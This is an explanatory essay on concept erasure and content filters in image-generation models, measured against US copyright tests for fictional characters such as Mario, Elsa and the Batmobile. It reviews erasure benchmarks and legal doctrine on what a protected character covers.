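# Where a forbidden concept ends: legal tests for protected characters as boundaries for concept erasure and content filters

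## What it means to forbid a concept, and what copyright protects

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Developers train them on large collections of captioned images, much of it under copyright, so the models can produce characters that belong to someone else, such as Mario, Spider-Man and Elsa. To prevent this, a developer can put filters around the model or use concept erasure, which changes the trained model or its generation process so that it stops producing a chosen concept but still produces others. Both approaches require deciding what counts as the character. Courts have faced a similar problem for nearly a century, because copyright protects some elements of a fictional character and leaves the rest free for anyone to use.

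Suppose a developer has erased Mario, the plumber of Nintendo's video games. A prompt with the name "Mario" now produces a clean-shaven man with an unfamiliar face, but he still wears a red cap and blue overalls and is jumping with one fist in the air. One engineer might say the character has been removed, since the face and moustache are gone. Another might disagree, since any child would still call the man Mario. They agree about what is in the picture but not about which attributes (features such as a colour, a garment or a habit) the word "Mario" covers, because the instruction to erase Mario didn't specify them.

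### From a prompt to a picture

Many image generators work by diffusion, which *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes. Training starts with pairs of images and captions. Software gradually adds random noise to each image until only static remains. A neural network then learns to reverse the process, with the caption as context, and training adjusts the network according to how well its cleaned-up image matches the original. To make a new picture, the system starts from static and applies the network repeatedly. Each pass removes some noise, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

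The model draws Mario from learned associations between words and visual features, rather than by looking him up in a gallery of stored characters, and a name is only one way to trigger those associations. Lee and colleagues gave the image generator Midjourney the prompt "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora". The pictures showed a dark-haired man with stubble, a brown jacket, a white shirt and a pouch slung across the shoulder, all features of Indiana Jones that the prompt didn't mention. Lee and colleagues also reprint a picture from another generator, DALL·E 3, that clearly resembles Mario. Its prompt asked for a figure with a red hat and blue overalls "similar to a well-known plumber".

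### Where a developer can step in

A prompt filter checks the user's request before the model runs. It takes little compute, but it checks only words, so the archaeologist prompt would pass any list of forbidden names. An output filter checks the finished image, so it can catch a character that nobody named if it can recognise that character. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system that blocks Spider-Man has to contain information about Spider-Man somewhere, even if the developer has removed it from the model.

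Concept erasure changes either the model or the steps it follows to generate an image. *SELECT* (2025) describes many methods as redirecting the concept to be erased towards an anchor, a substitute whose pictures should appear instead. Choosing an anchor involves a rough judgment about where the concept ends. For example, Mario's overalls will probably remain if the anchor is "plumber" but probably disappear if it is "man".

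Leaving a character out of the training data also requires deciding what counts as a picture of that character. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The collection has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only such things as people's own photographs from Disney World, but the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable Mickey. A developer who tried to prevent this would have to decide, before training, whether snapshots of people in Halloween costumes count as pictures of the character.

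### The erase set and the preserve set

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what erasure should achieve. It divides a universe of concepts $\mathcal{C}$ into an erase set $\mathcal{E}$, which contains the target and everything composed from it, and a preserve set $\mathcal{P} = \mathcal{C} \setminus \mathcal{E}$, so every concept belongs to one set or the other. The paper's benchmark combines everyday objects with an optional size, colour and material, each with three possible values. This gives 64 prompts for "car", from the bare word to "small red wooden car". If "car" is the target, all 64 belong to the erase set and "bus" belongs to the preserve set.

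The scheme works because it uses a tree of concepts drawn up beforehand, and because a red car is a kind of car. Mario's red cap is an attribute of the character rather than a kind of Mario. Characters are combinations of attributes, most of which also occur elsewhere, and no existing tree specifies how many of them make up the character.

Another formulation brings out a second gap. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) keeps prompts apart from images. It writes $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ for the prompts that correspond to the target and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ for the undesired images, and requires of the edited model $p_\theta$ that

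$$\Pr_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}.$$

In words, for every target prompt $c$, the chance that the resulting image $x$ is undesired must not exceed a small tolerance $\delta$. The condition does not cover other prompts. If "well-known plumber" is not a target prompt, the model can respond with a perfect image of Mario and still meet the condition. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) has the same limitation, since it requires images to have "no identifiable visual evidence" of the target only when the prompt contains the target's own words. It also does not specify whether a red cap counts as such evidence.

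A more serious problem is that the formula takes $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ as given. Somebody must supply it, and for a character that means classifying images nobody has made yet. The developer needs a boundary specification, a written statement of what counts as the target and what does not, precise enough to build and test a filter against. The lack of one may also cause engineering problems. Some erasure methods damage related concepts, and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) attributes much of this damage to the methods treating a target's identity and its shared visual structure as one signal.

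### What copyright protects and what it leaves free

Copyright law protects some of a character's attributes and leaves others free. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Copyright covers only original expression, the particular form that an author gave to the idea. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Mario. Anyone may draw a video-game plumber, but a picture that remains clearly recognisable as Nintendo's plumber can infringe. Because the statute excludes concepts from protection, a developer who erases the whole concept of a video-game plumber for copyright reasons removes something the law leaves free.

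Copyright doesn't protect stock elements either, even concrete ones. Lawyers call these *scènes à faire*, the things any work in a genre would contain. Lee and colleagues cite a decision about police stories set in the South Bronx, where the court held that drunks, prostitutes, vermin and derelict cars would appear in any realistic treatment. In their own example, an image model given the prompt "ice princess" produces portraits in blue and white, with flowing hair and ice crystals, that look a good deal like Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. Much of the likeness comes from standard ways of depicting wintry glamour, which Lee and colleagues class as unprotected even though some may have become standard because of the film.

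Before comparing two works, a court filters out the unprotected elements, leaving only protectable expression. This can remove the most conspicuous attributes. For example, the image model Stable Diffusion can reproduce a photograph of a woman named Ann Graham Lotz almost exactly. A viewer notices her face and hairstyle, but Lee and colleagues observe that the photographer has no claim to either. The photographer chose the lighting, framing and focal depth. One also cannot list attributes that are always safe. Bogen and colleagues note that a colour scheme may be a problem when it comes from one work and harmless when it comes from another. Style is even harder to classify. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) groups it with ideas and facts, which copyright does not cover, while Lee and colleagues call its legal treatment a difficult question.

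The amount of expression left after filtering determines how far protection reaches. Haviv and colleagues describe a range from thin protection, which stops only near-identical copies and suits a plain product photograph, to thick protection, which also covers looser imitation. Well-developed characters get thick protection. Courts normally compare one work with another, but in some character cases they have compared the defendant's figure with a character who appears across many of the plaintiff's works, treating the character as separate from any single film or drawing. A new pose is therefore no defence for an image model's output. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) gives the example of a copyrighted character shown dancing, which infringes just as much as the same character in a familiar stance.

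### Similarity and access

In US law, the degree of likeness that counts as infringement is called substantial similarity. Under an older formula from Judge Learned Hand, two works meet this standard if an ordinary observer who was not looking for the differences would overlook them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Hollywood, uses a two-part test, described in IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), a notice from the University of Akron's law school. The "extrinsic" part is objective, and a judge may decide it with the help of experts. The "intrinsic" part depends on whether an ordinary observer would find the works alike in their "total concept and feel". The plaintiff must satisfy both parts. Although the second part refers to "total concept", copyright law explicitly excludes concepts, and in Hong's account of two January 2026 rulings, *Top Gun and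 all that jazz*, the similarity must still be in protectable expression.

One of those two rulings has put the intrinsic test in doubt. The tattoo artist Kat Von D traced a photographer's portrait of Miles Davis to make a tattoo, and a jury found the tattoo and the photograph not substantially similar. A three-judge panel upheld the verdict in January 2026, but two of the judges asked the court to abandon a test they called "flawed" and "standardless", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*. In June the court vacated the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, as Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026) reported. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reported that the photographer's counsel urged the judges at the argument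 to drop the intrinsic test. A filter based on the Ninth Circuit's approach may therefore rely on a test that the court is about to change.

Likeness alone does not prove infringement, because copyright forbids only copying. The plaintiff must also show access, which *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) defines as a reasonable opportunity to view the original. Two artists who independently arrive at the same drawing may each own a copyright in it. An output filter can't distinguish copying from independent creation, since both could produce the same file. This limitation matters less for famous characters, because a model trained on much of the public internet has almost certainly had access to them. The CommonCanvas example suggests that access can come through holiday photographs. A developer can therefore reasonably assume that the model had access to well-known characters and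 concentrate on similarity.

### A protected character and an infringing image

Whether copyright protects a character and whether a given image infringes that copyright are separate questions. The best-known character test, the Ninth Circuit's three-part Towle test, covers only the first. Even if copyright protects Elsa, the ice princess pictures may be lawful because what they share with her is mostly stock material. A picture that unmistakably shows her may also be lawful if it is a parody that qualifies as fair use (the US exception for uses such as criticism and comment), or if she is a trivial detail in the background. Conversely, a court might find a cartoon magician too generic to protect but still hold that a near-duplicate of one particular drawing of him infringes the copyright in that drawing.

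A list of protected characters is therefore not enough for a developer to decide which images to block. Infringement also depends partly on facts that aren't in the image. Bogen and colleagues observe that distinguishing fair from unfair use requires context, such as what the user intends to do with the picture, and that generators typically don't have it. Whether to block parodies of Elsa is thus a policy choice that the developer has to make and write down.

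### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes its answer in advance, so anyone can apply it mechanically. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, states an aim and leaves somebody to apply it to the facts afterwards. A list of blocked names is a rule, and so is an output filter that blocks every image whose similarity score exceeds a set number, even if nobody can explain how the network computes the score.

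Substantial similarity is an unusually open standard. In 1930, Learned Hand wrote of the line between idea and expression: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Close cases usually go to juries, which need not give reasons, so a verdict on one pair of works offers little guidance on the next. Lee and colleagues conclude that no simple formula will work across works and genres. Cohen's mathematical treatment of copyright does not attempt one. It introduces a function that returns every work substantially similar to a given work, but never computes it. The mathematics is sound, but a filter needs a working version of that function.

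The difficulty for a developer is that software applies rules, while the law on offer is mostly a standard. A boundary specification has to turn at least part of the standard into rules without losing its sense. To be of use, it has to meet five demands:

1. It must cover unnamed instances. The archaeologist with the whip has to count if the resulting picture is Indiana Jones, whatever the prompt said, and so does a familiar character in a pose that no artist ever drew.

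2. It must spare what is similar but permitted. Bogen and colleagues worry that a model prevented from producing anything too close to Mickey Mouse may lose other cartoon mice, and that suppressing Spider-Man may take other superheroes in similar colours with him. Blocking is easy if nothing else matters. A generator that always returned random noise would never infringe, as *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* remarks, and it would be useless.

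3. Different people who apply it to the same image must reach the same answer, and so must a person and a program. This is where the intrinsic test looks weakest. Developers can measure agreement directly, by giving several reviewers the same text and the same pictures.

4. A developer must be able to test it before release. Courts judge an image after someone has made it and someone else has complained, whereas a filter has to work on its first day. The specification therefore needs example images on both sides of the line, chosen in advance, and a stated tolerance for error in each direction.

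5. It must say how it changes over time. According to Haviv and colleagues, courts filter out unprotected elements as of the date of the alleged infringement, and the result can move either way: a distinctive device can become a convention of its genre and lose protection, while a character can gain protection as its authors develop it. Fame alone does not make a character generic. A model's parameters stay as they were on the day of release unless someone edits them, so the specification needs a date, and a person whose job is to revise it.

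## Erasure experiments: what remains after a concept is removed

Researchers who develop erasure methods seldom write down where the target concept ends. They pick a word for the target, edit the model, and test it on some prompts that should no longer work and others that still should. Their published results nevertheless show roughly where the boundary falls. The edited models mostly stop drawing the target when the prompt names it, but they often still draw it when the prompt uses other words. They also get worse at drawing similar things.

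### Redirecting a target to an anchor

Redirection towards an anchor has a standard mathematical form, which *SELECT* gives as

$$\Delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\Delta}\Big[D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big)\Big].$$

$W$ is the original model's parameters, and $\Delta$ is the change that the method makes to them. $f_W(c)$ is the original model's response to a concept $c$, and $D$ measures how far apart two responses are. The target is $c_t$, the anchor is $a$, and $C_r$ is the set of other concepts. The first term compares the edited model's response to "Mario" with the original model's response to, say, "plumber", and is zero when they match. The second term compares the two models on the other concepts, and grows as the edit changes the responses to them. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The method seeks the $\Delta$ that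 minimizes the total.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, give a concrete version. Image models have layers, called cross-attention, in which the words of the prompt influence the picture. In each of these layers a matrix $W$ turns the numerical code for a word into a signal for the image. Write $t_i$ for the code of each target, $a_i$ for the code of its anchor and $k_j$ for the code of each concept to keep. The problem is then

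$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_i \big\|(W+\Delta)\,t_i - W a_i\big\|^2 \;+\; \sum_j \big\|\Delta\, k_j\big\|^2 .$$

The first sum adds up the squared differences between each target's new signal and its anchor's old one. The second adds up the squared changes in the signals of the concepts to keep. A formula gives the best $\Delta$ without further training, so these edits are fast. Sun and colleagues' variant rotates the matrix instead of adding to it, and erases 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds. They also divide the concepts to keep into a generic part, computed from the captions of a large image collection, and the target's near neighbours.

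Both formulas work on concepts that somebody has named, and neither specifies which of Mario's features must be removed. If the developer lists "red cap" among the concepts to keep, the method is designed to preserve red caps. Otherwise, the effect on red caps depends on how the model stores them, and "Mario" and "red cap" probably share many parameters.

### Red cars and blue couches

Saha and colleagues, whose definitions of the erase and preserve sets appeared earlier, built a benchmark called SEE to measure how well edited models respect those sets. It covers 79 everyday objects, and the optional sizes, colours and materials bring the total to 5,056 prompts. They generated four images for each prompt with the image model Stable Diffusion, before any edit and after each of six erasure methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn). CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a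 text, then classified the pictures. On most measures Saha and colleagues also put yes-or-no questions to three other models, which gave similar figures. These are the rates from CLIP:

| What CLIP found in the images | Unedited model | After erasure (range over six methods) |
|---|---|---|
| The target, for prompts in the erase set (target accuracy) | 92.7% | 23.1–34.4% |
| The requested object, for prompts in the preserve set (preserve accuracy) | 92.2% | 53.3–66.9% |
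| The erased superclass, for prompts that name a subclass (average of 11 superclasses) | 91.7% | 81.3–84.3% |
| The target's attribute on another object in the picture | 35.0% | 52.1–61.1% |

The most effective of the six erasure methods still produced the target concept in nearly one in four images. The method that best preserved other content failed on a third of the prompts it should not have affected.

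The third row is the most striking. Suppose the developer erases "vehicle". A car is a vehicle and a red car is a car, so all three belong to the erase set. The edited models stop responding to the word "vehicle", but prompts for cars, bicycles and their red or large variants still produced recognisable vehicles in 92–95% of images, against 96% for the unedited model. Similarly, erasing "food" left "a large pizza" intact. Kitchen and indoor objects did better, with rates of 57–66%. In seven of the eleven superclasses every method stayed above 80%. (The paper's text counts eight, but three methods fall just short on electronics.)

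Erasing "car" can leave "red car" intact, while erasing "red car" can damage "red bus". An edit can therefore miss variants of its target and also harm concepts outside it. Saha and colleagues plotted accuracy against distance from the target, measured by the number of attributes that differ between two prompts and by their CLIP similarity. Variants of the target survived more often when they were further from it, and concepts meant to be preserved suffered more when they were closer. The set of concepts to erase is defined by a hierarchy, but the edit's effects seem to depend on similarity to the target.

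The couch example shows two further failures. When the target is "couch" and the prompt mentions a blue couch and a potted plant, the edited model may leave out the couch and turn the plant blue. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage. It occurs in about a third of the unedited model's images, and erasure raises the rate by 17 to 26 percentage points. In another example, a bench disappears and the bird next to it becomes wooden. When the target is "blue couch", all the methods lose the ability to draw a blue chair, which erasure was supposed to leave unchanged.

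A blue potted plant does no legal harm, because nobody owns the colour blue. Leakage from a character could be a bigger legal problem. If a developer erases Mario and a prompt puts him next to a friend, the model might draw the friend in Mario's cap and overalls. Whether that matters depends on how much of Mario's protection rests on the outfit as a whole. SEE provides no evidence on this, because its concepts are ordinary objects and Saha and colleagues restricted the attributes to ones that recognition software can check.

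They also tried to close the gaps by erasing all 63 variants of "couch" that the attributes allow, such as "red couch" and "large couch". When they erased the whole list at once, the edited models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, although models edited with two of the methods still drew couch-like objects. The list is this short only because the benchmark allows three attributes with three values each. A corresponding list would be impossible to write out for a character who can wear anything and stand anywhere.

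### Names, descriptions and neighbours

The best current methods leave little room for improvement when the prompt names the character. *PEAK* (2026) reports an erasure of Snoopy, tested with 80 prompt templates and ten images per template. CLIP classified none of the images as Snoopy, and its accuracy on other concepts was 94.84%. But a classifier that picks one label from a list doesn't show which of Snoopy's features are still in the images. A white beagle with black ears and a different face might pass this test.

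Prompts that describe the target without naming it are harder. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, a benchmark first released in December 2025 and revised since, tested five methods on 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 copyright targets and seven kinds of unsafe content. They had ChatGPT write the descriptions, so "dog" becomes a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail. They also checked whether the edited model could still draw other concepts, some chosen at random from the same domain and some for their similarity to the target. Three of the methods erased objects reasonably well:

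| Objects, share of images | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target absent when the prompt names it | 5.7% | 89.7% | 82.6% | 98.6% |
| Target absent when the prompt describes it at length | 23.2% | 61.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Random other concept still present | 94.4% | 87.8% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| Similar other concept still present | 94.5% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 79.4% |

Even the unedited model sometimes fails to draw a dog from a description, so it serves as the baseline. It drew the described object in 76.8% of images, compared with 29.5% for the model edited with MACE. MACE thus left more than a third of the original ability to draw objects from descriptions, and about 1.5% of the ability to draw them from names. The other two methods, CA and FMN, barely erased objects even when prompts named them.

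The last two rows show damage to neighbouring concepts. For example, erasing bicycles can make a model worse at motorbikes. The unedited model handles random and similar concepts equally well, so the gap of 7 to 13 points between them after erasure comes from the edit. Tests of preservation that use only unrelated objects will miss most of this damage.

EMMA is less informative about copyright than its list of domains suggests, because all 30 copyright targets are brand logos, such as the Converse star. A logo has one correct form, while a character appears in different poses and clothes. The unedited model also draws logos badly, producing the right one in 42.7% of images when the prompt named it and 15.8% when the prompt described it at length, so the erasure methods had little to remove. Characters differ in this respect, as the unnamed archaeologist in the previous section showed, and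 EMMA's results for objects are probably a better guide to erasing them. A later section covers tests of deployed filters with described characters.

Other experiments directly measure how erasing one character affects the model's ability to draw others. *GEM* (2026) erases Stitch, the blue alien from a Disney film, from the newer image model FLUX and checks whether the model can still draw Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy. A method called EraseFlow removed Stitch completely, but average retention of the other three characters fell to 30.67%. With GEM's own method, Stitch was detected twice in 100 images, and retention stayed at 90%.

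Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion and measured the change in pictures of other characters with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far two collections of images differ, with zero for no difference. After erasure with MACE the distance for Mickey Mouse was 118. With AdaVD, which subtracts the target's signal while the picture forms and leaves the model's parameters alone, it was 5.72. Their own method, CARE, brought it down to 4.43, because it subtracts only part of that signal. It replaces the target's signal $t$ with the direction

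$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t,$$

where the rows of $B$ hold the signals of $M$ concepts to keep. The inverse matrix shrinks whatever $t$ has in common with those concepts, so what remains is mostly particular to Snoopy. A large $\gamma$ brings back the full subtraction, and a smaller one spares more of the shared structure.

This resembles how a court filters out stock elements before comparing two works. In CARE, however, the bank of kept concepts determines what counts as shared. If the bank contained Charlie Brown and Woodstock, the edit would tend to preserve features that Snoopy shares with them, some of which may be Charles Schulz's own expression. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE preserved the other characters better than AdaVD but removed less of Mickey. The CLIP score for his name fell from 26.57 to 22.55 with CARE and to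 19.93 with AdaVD.

All of these figures come from software that examines finished images. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept's absence from the outputs doesn't prove that the model has lost it, and that a detector can respond to a texture or a part when the complete concept isn't there.

### Five kinds of anchor

*SELECT* tested how much the developer's choice of anchor matters. It used ten targets, three of them characters, and changed the anchor while holding the erasure algorithm and its settings fixed. It sorted the anchors into five types. The percentages below are averages over all ten targets. Suppression is the fall in the model's response to the target, relative to the original model, and damage is the corresponding fall for neighbouring concepts.

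| Anchor type | For Pikachu | For Mickey Mouse | Suppression | Damage to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target overlap | "Pikachu character", "yellow cartoon mouse" | "Mickey Mouse character", "cartoon mouse" | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Shared visual | Raichu, "electric mouse" | Minnie Mouse, "mouse" | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| Generic or null | "cartoon character", empty text | "cartoon character", empty text | 12.9% | 2.6% |
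| Sibling exclusive | Charmander, Kirby, Hello Kitty and three others | Donald Duck, Goofy, Bugs Bunny and three others | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Far unrelated | "chair", "ambulance" | "ambulance", "knife" | 25.3% | 4.5% |

An anchor close to the target leaves most of the target in place, while a distant one removes more but does the most damage. *SELECT* recommends using sibling exclusive concepts as anchors. These belong to the same parent category as the target but lack its core attributes. On average, they suppressed the target more than generic anchors did, with slightly less damage.

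The effect of the anchor depends on the target. Averaged over a wider set of anchors, celebrities kept 7% of the original response and objects, which included Mickey Mouse and Spider-Man, kept 81%. Among the objects, broad concepts such as "dog" depended on the anchor more than narrow ones such as "corgi". This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to erase one particular character, since a single character is presumably closer to a narrow concept.

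From these results, *SELECT* derives a "semantic boundary specification", $\Gamma_t = (a_t^{\star}, B_t)$, where $a_t^{\star}$ is a single anchor and $B_t$ is a retention set of neighbours that the edit must leave unchanged. For Spider-Man, the anchor is Batman, and the retention set contains Iron Man, Superman, Wonder Woman, The Flash and Aquaman. With this specification, the classifier no longer found Spider-Man in any image, and variants of the name such as "Marvel Spider-Man" evaded the erasure in 0.67% of cases.

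This specification works well as engineering, but it doesn't define a clear boundary because it only lists six examples that fall outside it. It doesn't establish, for instance, whether a user may request an original hero in a red and blue suit with a web pattern. The anchor is also a problem because it steers requests for one company's superhero towards another company's. The sibling anchors for Pikachu and Mickey Mouse are all well-known commercial characters too. *SELECT* tests candidates for semantic fit but doesn't check whether anyone owns them.

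When a developer erases many characters, the best neighbours to protect around one character may themselves be due for erasure. *SELECT* acknowledges such conflicts, and its experiments with 100 celebrities and 100 artists replaced the individual retention sets with one predefined list. A developer who wanted to erase every superhero of one publisher would face the same conflict.

### A score with a moving threshold

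*SELECT* also includes a score for the balance between suppression and damage. In the object experiments it is

$$\text{BCTS} = \min\left(\frac{S}{\tau},\, 1\right)(1 - D), \qquad \tau = \max(0.05,\ 0.8\,S_{\max}).$$

$S$ is the share of images in which the classifier no longer recognises the target. $D$ measures damage to other concepts by adding the error rate on neighbouring concepts to the error rate on random ones. $S_{\max}$ is the best suppression among three anchors: an empty text, a fixed general word and the anchor that *SELECT* picks. Once an anchor reaches 80% of $S_{\max}$, further suppression gives it no advantage, and the comparison depends only on $D$.

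Redirecting Spider-Man to Batman suppressed him in every image, so the threshold is 80%. Redirecting him to "ground" left him recognisable in 18.5% of images, but the resulting 81.5% suppression is just over the threshold and counts as a full success. With error rates of 2.8% on neighbours and 11% on random concepts, "ground" scores 86.2 out of 100, compared with 93.6 for Batman. The score excludes variants of his name, which still produced Spider-Man in a third of images under "ground".

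This threshold may be reasonable for comparing anchors in a paper, but a developer can't use it as a release criterion because it depends on which other anchors the researchers tried. If the best of three anchors suppressed a character in only 40% of images, an anchor that suppressed it in 32% would count as sufficient.

### Who decides which attributes are defining

A sibling exclusive concept is defined by "core" or "defining" attributes, so which concepts qualify depends heavily on who identifies those attributes. *SELECT* uses a function $\text{Excl}(a, c_t)$ that equals 1 when the anchor and the target exclude each other in their core attributes. The researchers ask a language model, DeepSeek, for concepts that meet this description, with "dog", "raccoon" and "wolf" as sample answers for "cat". They do not compute the function from a list of attributes.

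Two automatic checks then narrow the candidates. The first uses words that people associate with the target, collected partly with a language model. BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, estimates how likely these words are to complete sentences such as "A key visual cue of X is ...", with each candidate in place of X. The candidates that make these words least likely pass. The second check selects the remaining candidate that reads most naturally in place of the target in ordinary prompts.

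*SELECT* lists words associated with a concept, which is the closest it comes to listing defining attributes. For "blood", the words include "red", "wound" and "stain". A similar list for Mario would surely include "red" and "plumber", neither of which belongs to Nintendo. It might well miss the proportions of his face, which are hard to describe in a single word and may matter much more in court.

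In the experiment with five anchor types, the researchers assigned the labels themselves, and the labels are uneven. They count "yellow cartoon mouse" as overlapping with Pikachu because, by their definition, it preserves the target's defining attributes, but they count "electric mouse" as merely looking similar. Likewise, they label "cartoon mouse" as overlapping with Mickey Mouse but "cartoon cat" as only resembling Hello Kitty. Copyright law would probably treat all four as ideas that anyone may draw. This doesn't invalidate the measurements, since the two ends of the scale are clear enough, but the middle, where a boundary has to run, rests on judgments that another team could easily make differently.

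### Other ways to set the scope

Some recent methods take the scope of erasure from a dictionary. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of other things. If the target is "mammal" and the prompt says "poodle", the system finds "poodle" among the descendants of "mammal" and removes the poodle. A special rule keeps it from confusing a baseball bat with the animal and removing it. On SEE, subclasses survived at an average rate of 10.0%, compared with 29.5% for the method it builds on. The leakage rate fell from 82.2% to 38.3%, close to that of the unedited model. Preserve accuracy remained at about 30%, which looks low, although Dai and colleagues caution that it isn't directly comparable with the figures for the six earlier methods.

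The hierarchy used by Dai and colleagues extends from a target concept to more specific terms, but for characters the problem often comes from more general ones. In their example, the target is "rose" and the prompt contains "flower". The model may well draw a rose, but suppressing "flower" would harm all other flowers. "Plumber" relates to Mario in much the same way. For names missing from WordNet, such as brand names, the system falls back on comparing CLIP similarity with a threshold. Many characters would presumably be handled this way, without the part of the system that produced most of the gain.

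*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) also relies on a hierarchy. It groups targets under a shared supertype, erases each group together, and measures whether the model then generates the supertype less well. This measurement would suit characters well, because a developer who had erased several cartoon mice would want to know whether the model could still draw a cartoon mouse. The method works less well when the targets share no supertype.

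Erasure systems can use the distance between concepts, instead of a dictionary, to choose which related concepts to remove. Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) observe in *GrOCE* that erasing "bear" can leave "grizzly" and "polar bear" behind, and describe concepts in these models as "entangled manifolds with fuzzy boundaries". Their system links words whose codes are similar, lets influence spread outwards from the target, and removes a cluster of the eight most strongly affected concepts. The cluster size is a setting, the same for every target. *SELECT* does nearly the opposite, treating close neighbours as concepts to protect. Both choices make sense for their own examples, since a grizzly is a bear and Iron Man isn't Spider-Man. But similarity alone can't distinguish the two situations, so somebody has to decide which neighbours are the target under another name.

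Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the legal question in *Erase but Preserve*. They worked with 80 animation characters and note that how much similarity the law permits varies between jurisdictions and platforms. They compute the anchor, rather than choosing a word for it, by minimising $\alpha\mathcal{L}_S + \beta\mathcal{L}_D$. $\mathcal{L}_S$ is small when the anchor's pictures have the same rough outline as the target's. $\mathcal{L}_D$ is small when the model, prompted with the anchor, does badly at reconstructing the fine details of a reference picture of the character. The result is a figure of similar build in a similar place, with different details. LLaVA-1.5, a model that interprets images, recognised the characters in 6.0% of pictures after erasure, down from 66.9%. A developer can adjust how strongly the anchor replaces the target.

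That adjustment is attractive because likeness comes in degrees, but Li and colleagues don't say which setting would satisfy which law. The method also acts only when the prompt contains a term from a prepared list. Most importantly, it assumes that details infringe and outlines don't, which is itself a legal judgment. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) instructs its grader, a GPT model, to compare silhouette and body proportions as well as colour palette and linework, so an image that Li and colleagues' procedure would favour could lose marks for keeping the outline. An image that shares some key features, such as hairstyle or main colours, gets a grade of 2. The clean-shaven man in the red cap and blue overalls would probably get about that. This grade would reflect the disagreement between the two engineers but not settle it, because someone would still have to decide whether an image graded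 2 may be released.

For many cartoon characters, the outline is among their most recognisable features, so treating it as free in every case seems unsafe. Li and colleagues also choose one clean reference image whose content "clearly defines the infringing features to be erased", but a single image shows only one costume and one way of drawing the character, and most long-lived characters have had several of each.

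## The Batmobile: a character whose appearance changes

Characters that last for decades change in clothing, proportions and sometimes their whole design. Anyone who wants to protect or erase such a character has to decide which features stay the same. The Ninth Circuit faced this problem in 2015 in a case about the Batmobile, Batman's car, which DC Comics has redrawn many times since 1941. The court set out the Towle test, which is used alongside two older tests from cases about a stage comedy and a detective novel.

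### How developed a character has to be

In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation et al*, Hand (1930) found that the film *The Cohens and The Kellys* did not infringe the play *Abie's Irish Rose*. In the play, a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman, and their fathers quarrel over religion until the birth of grandchildren reconciles them. The film also has a secret marriage and two quarrelling fathers, one Jewish and one Irish, but religion plays no part in it, and the fathers make peace over an inheritance.

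Hand described summarising a play again and again, leaving out more of its events each time. Each summary is more general than the last and still fits the play, until perhaps only the title remains. Somewhere in this "series of abstractions" the summaries pass from expression to idea, though Hand said nobody could ever fix the boundary. He admitted that any line would seem arbitrary, but thought courts still had to draw one.

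Hand reasoned in the same way about characters, using Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night*. If the play were under copyright, a writer who closely imitated Sir Toby Belch or Malvolio might infringe, but one who merely created a riotous knight who disturbs the household with his drinking, or a vain steward who falls for his mistress, would not. Hand concluded that "the less developed the characters, the less they can be copyrighted". He could say only that the lovers in *Abie's Irish Rose* were loving and fertile. The fathers in both works were quarrelsome and fond of display, but so were the stock comic figures of earlier decades.

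The playwright had submitted a chart that matched the characters by their emotions. Hand found its terms too general to be useful. "Love", for example, covered both a father whose son was his hope and joy and a father who showed his daughter affection only once. Hand preferred a spectator's overall impression of each character. The word lists that *SELECT* uses to describe a target have a similar weakness, although a visual word such as "red" has a narrower meaning than "love".

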